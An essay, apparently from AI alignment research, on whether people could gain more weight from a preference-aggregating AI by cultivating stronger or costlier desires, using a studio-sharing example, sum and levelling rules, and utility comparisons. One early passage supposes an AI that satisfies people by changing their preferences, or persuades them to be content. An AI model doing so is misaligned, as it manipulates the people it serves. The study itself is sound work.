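# Deliberately cultivating stronger desires to gain weight when an AI aggregates human values

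## What is the worry, and what does it assume?

Some proposals for advanced AI would have a single system act for many people. The system would find out what each person wants, combine the answers under a fixed rule, and carry out whatever the rule selects. People could try to sway the system by lying about their desires. They could also change the desires themselves, by deliberately coming to want something more strongly or to need more before they feel satisfied. Changing their desires might work even on a system that reads minds perfectly.

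Suppose Ines and Tomas live in a building with one spare studio on the top floor, and every January an AI system assigns it to whoever wants it more. The system measures their desires correctly, on a scale that means the same for both of them. Tomas wants the studio for woodwork at a strength of 7, and Ines wants it for painting at 6, so Tomas gets it. Ines knows how the system works, and she spends the year making herself want the studio more. She paints every evening at her kitchen table, reads painters' letters, goes upstairs to look at the north light, and stops going to her choir and chess club. By the next January she really does want the studio at 9, so the system takes it from Tomas and gives it to her.

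Nobody deceived anybody, and in both years the studio went to the person who wanted it more, as the designers intended. Tomas still seems to have some ground for complaint, since his own desire never weakened. He lost the studio because Ines worked on her desire with the system in mind.

Economists describe what a person wants by giving each possible outcome a number, called its utility, which is higher for outcomes the person prefers. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values, borrowed this method. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises the resulting view that a system serving many people should satisfy their aggregate preferences as far as possible.

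An aggregator is a system that chooses an outcome for many people by combining their preferences under a fixed rule. An accurate reader is an aggregator that observes people's real preferences directly, so false reports have no effect. Preference strength is how much a person wants one outcome over another, on a scale meant to be comparable between people. If Ines's utility is 6 with the studio and 0 without it, her preference strength is 6.

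Two families of rules matter most. Under the sum rule, the aggregator adds up everyone's utility for each outcome and chooses the outcome with the highest total. In the first January, the total was 7 if Tomas had the studio and 6 if Ines did. A year later, the totals were 7 and 9. When there is only one thing to hand out and nothing else is at stake, the aggregator following the sum rule gives it to the person with the stronger desire.

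Under a levelling rule, the aggregator chooses the outcome that makes people's welfare as equal as possible, or that helps the worst off first. Wanting something intensely gives a person no advantage unless it also leaves them worse off than others. Suppose Ines and Tomas shared the studio by the hour, and Ines came to need twice as many hours as before to be as content as Tomas. The aggregator would then give her some of his hours.

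Both kinds of rule appear in current technical work. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from the premise that aligning an algorithm whose decisions affect more than one person means deciding how to reconcile people who disagree. They derive ways to train a model to maximise the sum of utilities within limits, such as a cap on how much harm any one person suffers, and they treat protecting the worst-off person as a special case.

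### Lying, cultivating and being changed

Ines cultivated a stronger desire for the studio. Cultivation means deliberately changing what one really wants, or how much one wants it. She could instead have misreported her desire, by telling the system 9 when she wanted the studio at 6, or by faking enthusiasm whenever it was monitoring her. A system that measured desires accurately would have found that hers was still 6.

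Someone or something else can also change a person's desires. An advertiser, a friend who wanted Tomas out of the building, or the AI system itself might have influenced what Ines wants. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that one can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. A system with the goal of satisfying people might find it easier to change their preferences. *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* raises the possibility of a superintelligent AI persuading humans to be more content with the universe as it is.

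The subject here is cultivation alone, though its boundary is not perfectly sharp. If Ines hires a coach to deepen her love of painting, that still counts, even though the coach does part of the work, because she arranged it to get the studio. If she had taken up painting for its own sake and found a year later that she badly wanted more room, her desire would have grown just as much without any strategy. A system that used only her present desires could not distinguish these two histories.

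### Why accurate reading looks like a cure

Researchers worried about people gaming an aggregator have mostly focused on lying. They call a rule strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, and rules that take preference strength into account tend not to be strategyproof.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem in a common way of training AI models, in which people compare pairs of a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. It shows that labellers can manipulate both a method built to maximise total welfare and one built to protect the worst-off labeller. In the paper's example, one labeller disagrees strongly with all the others. That labeller overstates a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about, including the labeller, and so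 gains great influence over what the model learns. In the worst case, average welfare ends up close to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that closing the loophole severely limits the welfare a method can guarantee. Without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k labellers can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable welfare, which is a hundredth when there are a hundred labellers. Their median-based method does much better, but only on a restricted class of problems, and even there it is only approximately strategyproof.

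Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a different fix. For each choice the system will face, it uses the direction of each participant's preference and ignores the strength, which leaves nothing to exaggerate. The drawback is that somebody who cares enormously about a choice counts for no more than somebody who barely cares.

An accurate reader seems to escape this bind, because it could weigh strength as finely as the designers liked and exaggeration would be pointless. Economists had the same hope long before current AI systems existed. *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value* (Krajbich et al., 2009) takes up the free-rider problem, in which people understate how much they value a shared good, such as a security guard for their block, because those who admit to valuing it have to pay more. The paper notes that the problem would be straightforward if the group's leaders knew everyone's real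 valuation.

So the team tried reading the valuations from the brain. Subjects lay in a brain scanner while a screen showed them what an abstract good was worth to them, either a low sum (up to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10). Software guessed from the scan whether the value was high or low. The subjects then reported a value themselves, and they faced a higher tax if the report and the guess disagreed. The experimenters told them that the software was right about 60% of the time, but its actual accuracy was 56%, barely better than chance. Even so, the ten subjects almost always told the truth. Those with low values lied in about 3.5% of cases, and those with high values in about 0.5%. The groups captured 93% of the best possible gain. In theory, the best scheme without a scanner would have captured 23%.

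In Caltech's news report on the study, Antonio Rangel, one of the four researchers, imagined deciding whether a new highway was worth building by scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from it, instead of holding a vote. Such scans would come close to an accurate reading of how much people value public spending.

The experiment is good evidence about lying, but it could not have shown anything about cultivating stronger desires, because the experimenters set how much the good was worth to each subject. A subject whose screen showed $9 received $9 if the group bought the good, and could not change that amount by trying to want the good more. With a real project such as a highway, how much voters want it is partly up to them.

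If an AI reads people's desires accurately, they can't gain by misreporting them. But their real desires still determine who gets what, so anyone who can change those desires can change the outcome, with no lie for the AI to detect.

Economic theory developed for another purpose gives this some support. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) reviews models in which people inherit preferences, act on them, and do well or badly as a result. In one example, two people fish the same lake, and the more one fishes, the less the other gets for any given effort. If both care only about their own payoff, each puts in an effort of 4 and gets a payoff of 16. Suppose instead that one of them is truly spiteful and counts half of the other's payoff as a loss, and that each can see what the other wants. The ordinary fisher knows the spiteful one will fish hard, and so cuts back to about 3.87.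 The spiteful one goes up to about 4.52 and gets a payoff of about 16.02, a tiny gain, while the ordinary fisher's payoff drops to about 15. If both are spiteful, each gets about 14.8, so everyone is worse off when spite is widespread.

Spite is an advantage here only if it is real, because the other person can see it and can tell when someone is pretending.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2005), in *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences*, report a far more general result from a companion paper: in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's aims, some amount of the distortion benefits the player. They explain that a slight distortion makes the player's own choices only negligibly worse but can noticeably change other people's behaviour. They trace the idea back at least to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work on the value of being committed to a course of action.

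The parallel with Ines is loose. Nobody in these models decides to become spiteful; selection produces spite over generations. The other players also respond out of self-interest, whereas an aggregator would respond because its designers gave it a rule. But in both cases, when others act on what a person really wants, really wanting something different can be an advantage.

### What has to be true

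The worry needs four things to hold at once.

1. Preference strength can be compared between people. Ines's 9 has to mean more than Tomas's 7 on a common scale, and not just be a bigger number on a private scale of her own. A levelling rule needs a common scale as well, for how well off each person is.

2. The rule responds to it. If the residents of the building voted on who should have the studio, Ines would have one vote whether she wanted it at 6 or at 9, and she would have wasted her year. Designers may well want a rule that does respond, though. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists giving more weight to strongly held positions among the ethically defensible options, and likens it to the way people vote with their money in a market.

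3. People can change it. Ines must be able to bring about a stronger desire because she has decided to, or at least to arrange her life so that one grows. It also has to be a desire that an accurate reader would recognise as hers, and not an excitement she has worked up for the day.

4. They know this before the system reads them. Ines knew the rule, she knew roughly when the reading would come, and she had a year. A system that read everyone once, without warning, would give nobody the chance to prepare.

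Any of these four assumptions might hold for the systems people are likely to build, but none obviously does. Advances in AI could make it much easier to read people's desires accurately and still leave all four unsettled.

### Where the question has come up before

Very little has been written on exactly this case. Baum comes closest, surveying ways someone might bias an AI system that follows society's aggregate values, from deciding who counts as a member of society to killing those who disagree. Baum defines manipulation as any action that alters the aggregate so that the resulting choice suits the person acting, which is broad enough to cover Ines's year of painting. But Baum's example of people manipulating their own measured values is tactical voting, a form of misreporting in which a voter passes over a favourite with no chance of winning and backs a lesser option. Baum also observes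 that writers on the subject have mostly treated people's values as fixed, with a few exceptions such as Stuart Russell's brief discussion of "preference engineering".

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list changing preferences and bad incentives as separate difficulties for preference-based alignment. Cultivation is where the two meet.

The material for an answer therefore has to come from older debates. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people who act strategically, supplies the theory of misreporting. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, for example, models people who choose which utility functions to submit to a rule that rescales them to a common standard and then adds them up. Sobel found that the stable results include the divisions of goods a market would reach if everybody had equal income. The analysis assumes that people's true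 utilities stay fixed and only the submitted ones change. Extending it to cultivated desires would require deciding whether to judge the result by what a person wanted before the change or after it.

Welfare economists have argued for most of a century about whether anyone can compare utilities between people. Philosophers have asked what the sum rule would require us to give a "utility monster", Robert Nozick's imagined being who gains more from every resource than others lose by giving it up. Psychologists have studied how far people can steer their own desires.

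The closest debate in moral philosophy is about expensive tastes, which are tastes that make people need more resources than others to reach the same welfare. According to *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* (2015), Ronald Dworkin objected that a society aiming at equal welfare would have to compensate people for such tastes even when they had cultivated them on purpose. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, noted that philosophers had argued over whether to compensate people who choose an expensive taste but had not explored why anyone would make this apparently irrational choice.

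## What would it mean to want something more strongly than another person does?

Ines got the studio because her desire scored 9 and Tomas's scored 7. Comparing those scores requires a scale that means the same thing for both of them, and anyone building a real system would have to find one. The obvious place to look is people's choices.

### What choices reveal

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to turn choices between gambles into numbers. Suppose the building also has a damp basement room, and Ines likes the studio best, the basement room second, and having no room least. We assign the studio a utility of 6 and no room a utility of 0. To find the basement room's utility, we offer her a choice between that room for certain and a lottery ticket that gives her either the studio or no room. If she finds the two equally good when the ticket has a 50% chance of winning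 the studio, the basement room has the same utility as the ticket, which is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.

Multiplying all her utilities by ten makes the studio worth 60 and the basement room 30. She still chooses a ticket with a 60% chance of the studio over the basement room, because the ticket wins by 36 to 30, compared with 3.6 to 3 on the old numbers. Adding 100 to each of the old numbers doesn't change her choice either, since the ticket then wins by 103.6 to 103. Anyone can replace a person's utility U with aU + b, where a is positive, without changing any of that person's choices. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, with different zeros and different sizes of degree.

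On every version of the numbers, the step from the basement room to the studio is still as big as the step from nothing to the basement room. So we can learn from Ines's choices how much she wants the studio compared with other things she wants, but not how her desire compares with Tomas's. If all her desires became ten times as strong overnight, she would make the same choices, and a system that read only those choices would record no change.

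Her year of painting was different, because her desire for the studio grew while her other desires stayed the same or faded. With the studio at 9 and the basement room still at 3, she would give up the basement room for any ticket with a better than one-in-three chance of winning the studio, and a system could detect that.

The philosopher Williams imagines two men whose choices always match. Both run rather than watch television, but one hates both activities and hates running less, while the other loves both and loves running more. Williams takes it as a fact that the second man wants to run more than the first does, even though nothing they choose would show it.

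Some economists have denied that there are facts about whether one person wants something more strongly than another. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody can compare two people's satisfactions, because we cannot learn by introspection what is going on in someone else's mind. He accepted such comparisons in economics as value judgements, but not as science. Even Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, likened adding up different people's happiness to adding apples to pears (quoted in Binmore, 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*).

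But doing without comparisons between people is hard. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of someone who donates $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region. The donor surely loses less than the child can expect to gain. They also say that economists who tried to judge policies without comparing people in effect assumed that an extra dollar does as much for a rich person as for a poor one.

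They also separate two comparisons that are easy to confuse. A unit comparison compares gains and losses, such as whether Ines gains more from getting the studio than Tomas loses by giving it up. A level comparison compares how well off people are, such as whether Ines without the studio is worse off than Tomas without it. The sum rule needs only unit comparisons when the population is fixed, while a levelling rule needs level comparisons.

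### Measuring a desire against the person's other desires

One possible common scale is what a person would give up. If Ines would pay $300 a month for the studio and Tomas only $200, she seems to want it more. But $200 may be most of what Tomas has left after rent, while Ines may barely notice spending $300.

One way around this is to measure each desire against everything else the same person wants. Ines's scale runs from 0, the worst outcome she can conceive of, to 1, the best. Tomas's scale is built the same way, and we compare how far the studio moves each of them up their own scale. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argued that anyone who equates welfare with the satisfaction of preferences has to compare people this way. Someone at the bottom of their own scale has no preferences satisfied, so the claim that Tomas's bottom is lower than Ines's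 has to rest on something other than preference satisfaction, such as how much he suffers there.

The method needs numbers with a top and a bottom. Hausman argued that rankings alone let us tell only who is at the top, at the bottom or somewhere in between. Counting how many options lie below the studio doesn't help, because there is no right way to decide what counts as a separate option.

The method ranks people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off, since their actual lives fall further short of the best they can imagine. Hausman did not recommend the method, and took results like this as a reason to stop equating welfare with satisfied preferences. Weintraub (1996) replied, in a critical note under the same title, that Hausman's arguments for the method fail, and that his demand for ethically acceptable comparisons would also count against other plausible accounts of welfare. Designers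 might still want this kind of rescaling, or normalisation, as a defence against cultivated desires.

### Counting the differences a person notices

Edgeworth's *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879) proposed a natural unit of pleasure, the smallest increase that a person can perceive. Psychologists had already studied such thresholds for weights, lights and sounds. They call them just-noticeable differences, and usually define one as the smallest change that someone detects 75% of the time. Edgeworth held that one such step of pleasure is worth the same whoever feels it. If Ines's pleasure is ten steps above nothing and Tomas's is five, hers counts for as much as two people each feeling a pleasure equal to his.

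In an earlier book, Edgeworth had written a person's pleasure as k × (f(y) − f(β)), where y is what the person receives, β is the least that gives any pleasure, and f is a function that rises more and more slowly. The number k is the person's capacity for pleasure, so maximising the total means giving more to people with a higher k. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reports that Edgeworth thought a being's k came from its place in the order of evolution. He did not think Mr. Pongo, a famous gorilla of the day, should count as much as a person, and he went on to rank classes, sexes and races by the same reasoning.

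Edgeworth knew of the objection that capacity for pleasure comes from education. He replied that nobody could believe this given what was known about heredity. His reply matters here because if education can raise this capacity, a year of painting might raise it too.

The modern version drops the hierarchy. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, start from an example by R. Duncan Luce. Nobody can choose between a cup of coffee with ten grains of sugar and one with eleven, but most people can choose between no sugar and a spoonful. So a person prefers x to y only when u(x) − u(y) is bigger than some threshold, δ. Multiplying u by ten also multiplies δ by ten, so the number of δ-sized steps between two options stays the same. That number can be worked out from choices alone, and it offers a way to compare the strength of Ines's and Tomas's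 desires.

Argenziano and Gilboa add the condition that when a change affects only one person's share, society should prefer it exactly when that person does, and should ignore differences too small for that person to notice. They prove that society must then divide each person's utility by that person's own δ and add up the results, a rule they sum up as "one person, one jnd" (just-noticeable difference), at least when comparing allocations that are whole steps apart.

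Choices therefore reveal more than textbook theory implies. If Ines's desires grew tenfold and her threshold didn't, she would start to choose firmly between options that used to leave her indifferent. Her choices wouldn't show the change if her threshold also grew tenfold.

Suppose the studio is available for up to 20 hours a week. Tomas notices a difference of one hour, while Ines notices only differences of two hours or more, so the full 20 hours are worth 20 steps to him and 10 to her. After a year of painting in changing light, she notices every half-hour. The same 20 hours are now worth 40 steps to her, twice as many as to Tomas.

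Argenziano and Gilboa see a problem of this kind in their own proposal. If two people share a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one, the fine bottle goes to the connoisseur, who perceives more differences in quality between the two. That seems unfair, especially if the connoisseur developed that palate by being able to afford good wine. They answer that society should give the novice some good wine early on. In their model, drinking good wine makes a person better at appreciating it, up to a limit, so society would later have two appreciative drinkers. They treat a cultivated taste as an investment and do not consider the possibility that someone might cultivate one to get the fine bottle.

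A deeper objection is that noticing more is not obviously the same as wanting more. A fussy tenant might prefer each of forty slightly better grades of light to the one before, and still care less about all forty together than Tomas cares about having a workbench. Argenziano and Gilboa can reply that a step counts only if it is enough to sway a choice, so seeing a difference adds no weight by itself. But this still treats every such step as equally important, which Edgeworth offered as a practical assumption that would not withstand every metaphysical doubt.

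### Feelings and brain signals

Williams says the two runners differ in what they feel, since one finds almost everything unpleasant and the other almost everything pleasant. Williams assumes that all human feelings lie in a single space, with pleasantness along one dimension and arousal along the other, much as people's colour experiences are thought to lie in a single space of colours. One person's pleasure can then be greater than another's. On Williams's account, how strongly someone wants something depends partly on which desires would make best sense of their feelings as well as their choices.

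Feelings can still mislead about how strongly someone wants something. Williams points out that honest criticism may sting even when a person wants it. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman (2025) says that seeing his daughter again is among the things he wants most, yet the desire stays in the background while he writes because he is confident that he will see her. He also notes that smokers report stronger cravings when they believe they will soon be able to smoke. If the building's system measured feelings each January, just before assigning the studio, it might find the strongest feelings in whoever expected to win.

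Another option is to measure the brain directly. Burdman discusses a theory that wanting something consists in the brain treating it as a reward, and that the desire is stronger when the thing produces a bigger signal of the kind that drives learning. He thinks this captures one of several dimensions of desire strength, none of which takes priority over the others. He also notes the odd implication that nobody ever consciously experiences a desire.

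Even a perfect brain scan couldn't show by itself whether Ines wants something more than Tomas does, because somebody would have to decide that equal signals from their brains mean equal desires. The experimenters who scanned people's valuations of a shared good avoided this decision by setting every value in dollars. Edgeworth adopted a general answer from the psychologist Alexander Bain, which was to treat identical outward signs as evidence of identical inner states. People already do this with faces and voices, and it may be no worse a principle for brains. Whether a stronger signal would mean more enjoyment, or only more wanting, is a separate question for psychology.

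### Preferring to be one person or another

The economist John Harsanyi based comparisons between people on preferences about whom to be. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena may also prefer eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. Philosophers call this an extended preference.

Applied to the studio, this means imagining an even chance of becoming Ines or Tomas, complete with that person's desires, and deciding who should have the studio. Anyone who answers "Ines" is treating her gain as bigger than his, which is the comparison the sum rule needs.

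But people may answer differently. Harsanyi thought that they would all agree if they knew enough, because genes and upbringing explain why preferences differ, and a full description of each life can include its genes and upbringing. Broome objected that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In an example that Greaves and Lederman borrow from him, Olga values scholarship and Neil values money. Olga can learn exactly how Neil came to love money and still not want a life of loving money and having it, because her own upbringing still shapes what she prefers.

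Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences cannot provide the comparisons between lives they were meant to provide. If well-informed people go on disagreeing about whom they would rather be, a theory built on their answers will either override what some people prefer for their own lives or leave almost every pair of lives incomparable, since a single dissenter is enough to make a pair incomparable. Insisting that fully rational people always agree would make what Ines would rationally prefer depend on what everybody else would, which is strange.

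Greaves and Lederman suggest instead that preference strength might be a basic fact, comparable between people and not made up of anything else. We do say, for example, that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than a second child does. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, also argues that we should make progress by distinguishing desires from preferences. Greaves and Lederman admit that hardly anyone has explored the idea of basic strength. A designer cannot use it until someone explains how to measure it.

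Greaves and Lederman also assume for most of their paper that people's preferences never change, because they know of no good way to judge a whole life across a fundamental change in preference. They point out that one could treat a person before and after such a change as two people. On that view, saying that Ines's desire rose from 6 to 9 already requires a common scale for the earlier and later Ines, even before comparing her with Tomas.

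### Wanting it more, enjoying it more, minding its loss more

"She wants it more" can describe at least three changes, which often but not always occur together. Ines might pursue the studio harder, get more pleasure from having it, or become more upset at being refused.

According to Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, most philosophers who equate welfare with getting what one wants would agree that a stronger desire makes satisfaction more beneficial and frustration worse. Satisfaction in this sense means only that the world is as the person wants it to be, whether or not they feel content. Burdman gives the example of a temporarily depressed friend who still wants you to do well at work but can feel no joy on hearing of your promotion.

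A person can also pursue something without being attracted to it. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. Ines could end the year unable to stop campaigning for the studio even though the thought of painting there didn't appeal to her. Her choices would still suggest a very strong desire.

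At the start, Ines is at 6 with the studio and 0 without it. If she learns to enjoy it more, she might be at 9 with it and still at 0 without it. If she lets its absence torment her, she might stay at 6 with it and fall to −3 without it. The gap is 9 in both cases, so they are the same in a unit comparison, but they differ in a level comparison because her distress puts her at −3 without the studio. If she only pursues the studio harder, she is still at 6 and 0 on a scale based on feelings, even though she would sacrifice far more to get it.

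### What would move each scale

A person who wanted to register as wanting something more strongly would have to do different things under different scales.

| Scale | What Ines would have to change | What it would cost her |
|---|---|---|
| Her other desires | Want the studio more than before compared with everything else, which she can also achieve by wanting everything else less | Choir, chess and whatever else she stops caring about |
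| Noticeable differences | Learn to notice, and to mind, smaller differences in what the studio offers | Practice, and irritation at flaws she used to overlook |
| Felt intensity | Feel more eagerness, more pleasure or more disappointment, depending on what the system measures | Not much for one afternoon, but a great deal if the system measures her for months |
| Brain reward signals | Make the studio a stronger reward for her brain | Hard to say, and she may be unable to undo it |
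| Extended preferences | Make her life with the studio look better, or her life without it look worse, to people imagining being her | A worse life if she loses, in the case where she worked on the loss |

Suppose Ines spends her year learning to enjoy everything more, so that painting, choir, chess and breakfast all thrill her twice as much as before. Her desire for the studio feels twice as strong, but it is no stronger relative to her other desires, so a system that compared them would give her no more influence. Now suppose instead that she loses interest in everything else and feels the same as before about painting. The system that compared her desires would record a much stronger desire for the studio, while one that measured feelings would record no change.

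When designers choose a scale, they also choose which changes to themselves would give people more influence, whether or not the designers realize it. On the first scale in the table, people gain influence by narrowing their lives. If the scale counts noticeable differences, they gain it by learning to notice finer ones. If it measures distress at being refused, they gain it by becoming more easily distressed.

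## Which changes in desire does each rule reward?

Even if the designers find a scale that compares Ines and Tomas correctly, how Ines would have to change herself to get more studio time depends on the aggregator's rule. Under the sum rule, she should learn to get more out of each hour, and under a levelling rule, she should learn to get less.

### Stronger desires and costlier desires

In this version, the aggregator divides the studio's week between Ines and Tomas instead of giving the room to one of them. Ines gets a share *x* and Tomas gets the rest, 1 − *x*. Each person's utility is *a* times the square root of their share, where *a* measures how much that person gets out of studio time. The square root gives diminishing returns, so a quarter of the week is worth half as much as the whole week. At the start, *a* = 1 for both of them, so both rules split the week in half.

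An aggregator following the sum rule can proceed as Edgeworth imagined, handing out the good in small pieces and giving each piece to whoever gains most from it. An extra sliver of time adds utility at the rate a/(2√x), which falls as x grows. The best split is the one where the next sliver would add the same amount for either person:

a/(2√x) = 1/(2√(1 − x)), so x = a²/(1 + a²).

If Ines doubles her a from 1 to 2, her share rises from 1/2 to 4/5.

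A levelling rule makes their welfare equal, so a√x = √(1 − x) and x = 1/(1 + a²). Doubling a now cuts her share to 1/5, because a fifth of the week does as much for her as four fifths does for Tomas. To get four fifths, she has to halve a, because she then needs four times as much studio time as he does to be equally well off.

The sum rule therefore rewards stronger desires, where each extra hour adds more to a person's welfare, while the levelling rule rewards desires that leave a person needing more hours to reach a given level of welfare. With a√x, raising a has the first effect and lowering it has the second, but other changes to a desire can have both effects at once.

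Suppose Ines comes to feel miserable without the studio. Having it all week is still worth 1 to her, but having none of it is now worth −1, so her utility is 2√x − 1. Each extra hour adds twice as much utility as before, since it also relieves her misery, so the sum rule gives her 4/5 of the week. The levelling rule gives her 16/25, because she is now worse off than before with anything less than the whole week. If she instead became unhappier by the same amount whatever her share, only the levelling rule would give her more time.

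| Ines's utility from a share x | Her share under the sum rule | Her share under the levelling rule |
|---|---|---|
| √x (no change) | 50% | 50% |
| 2√x (gets twice as much out of it) | 80% | 20% |
| ½√x (gets half as much out of it) | 20% | 80% |
| 2√x − 1 (miserable without it) | 80% | 64% |
| √x − ½ (gloomier whatever she gets) | 50% | 83% |

A levelling rule meant to stop people from intensifying their desires would still reward those who intensified them by learning to suffer when those desires went unmet.

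Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, used nearly the same set-up, with a cake of fixed size in place of the studio. He pointed out that the sum rule produces equal welfare if everyone has the same utility function, and called this "egalitarianism by serendipity". When utility functions differ, the rule can give less income to someone who is already worse off. In Sen's example, a disabled person gets half as much utility from any income as a "pleasure-wizard" does, so the sum rule gives the wizard more income. With square-root utilities, the wizard would get four fifths of the total.

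Sen was careful not to say that the sum rule always works against people who are badly off. Some of them would gain more from an extra dollar than other people would, as Ines would from an extra hour if she were miserable without the studio.

He also criticised leximin, the levelling rule that ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person, breaks ties by the second worst-off, and so on. It gives extra income to people who have to be "deluged in champagne and buried in caviar" to reach the welfare that others get from a sandwich and a beer. It also ignores how much anyone gains or loses. If two people could have welfare levels of 3 and 2, or of 10 and 1, leximin picks 3 and 2.

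Someone seeking more weight would imitate the people in Sen's two complaints, the pleasure-wizard under the sum rule and the champagne drinker under leximin, though Sen was not discussing people who had chosen to be like this. Economists have long considered whether such differences come from experience. Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* discusses the argument that a rich man's upbringing and training let him get considerably more satisfaction from a thousand pounds than a poor man could.

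In a large group, most of the loss from a successful change falls on people who will barely notice it. Suppose Ines shares the studio with 99 others who all have a = 1. If she doubles her a under the sum rule, or halves it under the levelling rule, her share rises from 1% to almost 3.9%, and each of the others loses about 3% of their share.

### How far could a self-made utility monster go?

In 1974, Robert Nozick objected to the sum rule by imagining a utility monster, a being that gains enormously from every resource. If one existed, the rule would seem to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Unlike Nozick's monster, Ines would have to turn herself into such a being.

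Under the sum rule's formula, she would get 99% of the week at a = 10 and 99.99% at a = 100. Diminishing returns slow the growth of her share but don't stop it. Tomas always keeps some time, because his first few minutes in the studio are worth so much to him.

How much they slow it depends on how quickly returns diminish. If we replace a√x with axᵖ, where p is between 0 and 1, a lower p means that extra time loses value faster. Under the sum rule, the ratio of Ines's share to Tomas's is then a to the power 1/(1 − p). When she doubles her a, she gets 68% of the week if p = 0.1, 80% if p = 0.5, and 99.9% if p = 0.9.

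Quickly diminishing returns limit how much an intense member can gain under the sum rule, but they increase how much a demanding member can gain under the levelling rule. The ratio of Ines's share to the other person's is now (1/a)^(1/p), so when she halves her a, she gets 99.9% of the hours if p = 0.1 and 68% if p = 0.9. When extra hours do little for anybody, a hard-to-please person needs many more of them to reach everyone else's level.

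Without diminishing returns, the sum rule gives everything to whoever gets even slightly more happiness from each unit of resources. In *Expensive Tastes and Utility Monsters*, Studebaker compares himself with a brother who loves flying planes and riding motorcycles. He supposes that he gets 1.5 units of happiness from each unit of resources and his brother gets 0.75. With 120 units to divide, making them equally happy requires giving Studebaker 40 and his brother 80, but the sum rule gives Studebaker all 120.

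Studebaker then drops the assumption of fixed rates. He would soon run out of things he wanted to buy, while his brother knows of many very expensive things he would enjoy. With enough money to divide, his brother would become the more efficient one. An expensive taste can therefore reduce a person's share when there is little money to divide and increase it when there is a lot, so someone cultivating such a taste would need to know how much there will be.

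Edgeworth concluded that people should get equal shares in a famine, even if they differ in their capacity for pleasure, because if going without is painful enough, nobody's refined pleasures can make up for someone else's hunger. Ines could gain a lot of studio time by wanting it more, but she would gain much less of the last food in the building by wanting that more.

A levelling rule can also produce a utility monster. If Ines lowers her a to 0.1, she gets 99% of the week, and she and Tomas each end up with a welfare of about 0.1, compared with 0.71 at the start. In *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, Barta (2024) reports that Nozick thought a rule of helping the worst off first was open to this kind of exploitation too.

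Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, replied that Nozick's monster is not a good objection to the sum rule. Giving one being all of humanity's resources would be best only if that being's life were millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. Parfit argued that we cannot imagine such a life even dimly, and that we cannot test a moral principle on a case we cannot imagine. In an earlier version that Barta quotes, Parfit compared the gap between the monster's life and the best human life to the gap between the best human life and an oyster's. Barta answers that a monster poses a problem in theory as long as it is possible, and that somebody might one day build an artificial one.

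Parfit's reply reassures us about people like Ines in the extreme case, since nobody will make their life millions of times better through practice. But Ines needs a far smaller change. We can easily imagine someone getting twice as much out of painting as she used to, and in the two-person example that is enough to get her four fifths of the week.

### Becoming someone and claiming to be someone

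A commenter on the forum post *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* suspected that people's hostility to the utility monster is aimed at a being that only claims to be one to get more resources. An AI that read desires accurately would detect the lie, but a short proof shows that someone who actually changes their desires can gain exactly what the lie would have gained them had it been believed. The proof is not from the literature, but it uses only standard definitions.

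The aggregator's rule, f, takes everyone's preferences and selects an outcome. Ines's current preferences are u, everyone else's are v, and u′ is another set of preferences she could cultivate.

1. Suppose the aggregator trusts what people report. Ines keeps u but reports u′, and the aggregator chooses f(u′, v).

2. Suppose instead that the aggregator is an accurate reader, and Ines really comes to have u′. The aggregator applies the same rule to the same preferences, so it again chooses f(u′, v).

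3. Let the earlier Ines judge the result. She prefers it to what she would have got by staying as she was when u(f(u′, v)) > u(f(u, v)). This is also the condition for gaining from the lie.

4. The same holds for every person, whatever the others want, and for every change that person could make. So a rule is safe from cultivation, over the changes people can make, exactly when it is strategyproof over those changes.

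In the studio example, if Ines's a is 1 but she reports it as 2 to an aggregator that accepts her report, she gets four fifths of the week. That is worth √0.8 = 0.89 to her, compared with 0.71 for half the week. If she instead raises her a to 2 and the aggregator measures it accurately, she gets the same four fifths, which is also worth 0.89 by her original desires.

The proof relies on the earlier self judging the result. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, defines manipulation as getting a result one prefers to the honest one by misrepresenting one's preferences. A liar has only one set of preferences by which to judge the result, but someone who cultivates a desire has had two, and the later self may judge it differently.

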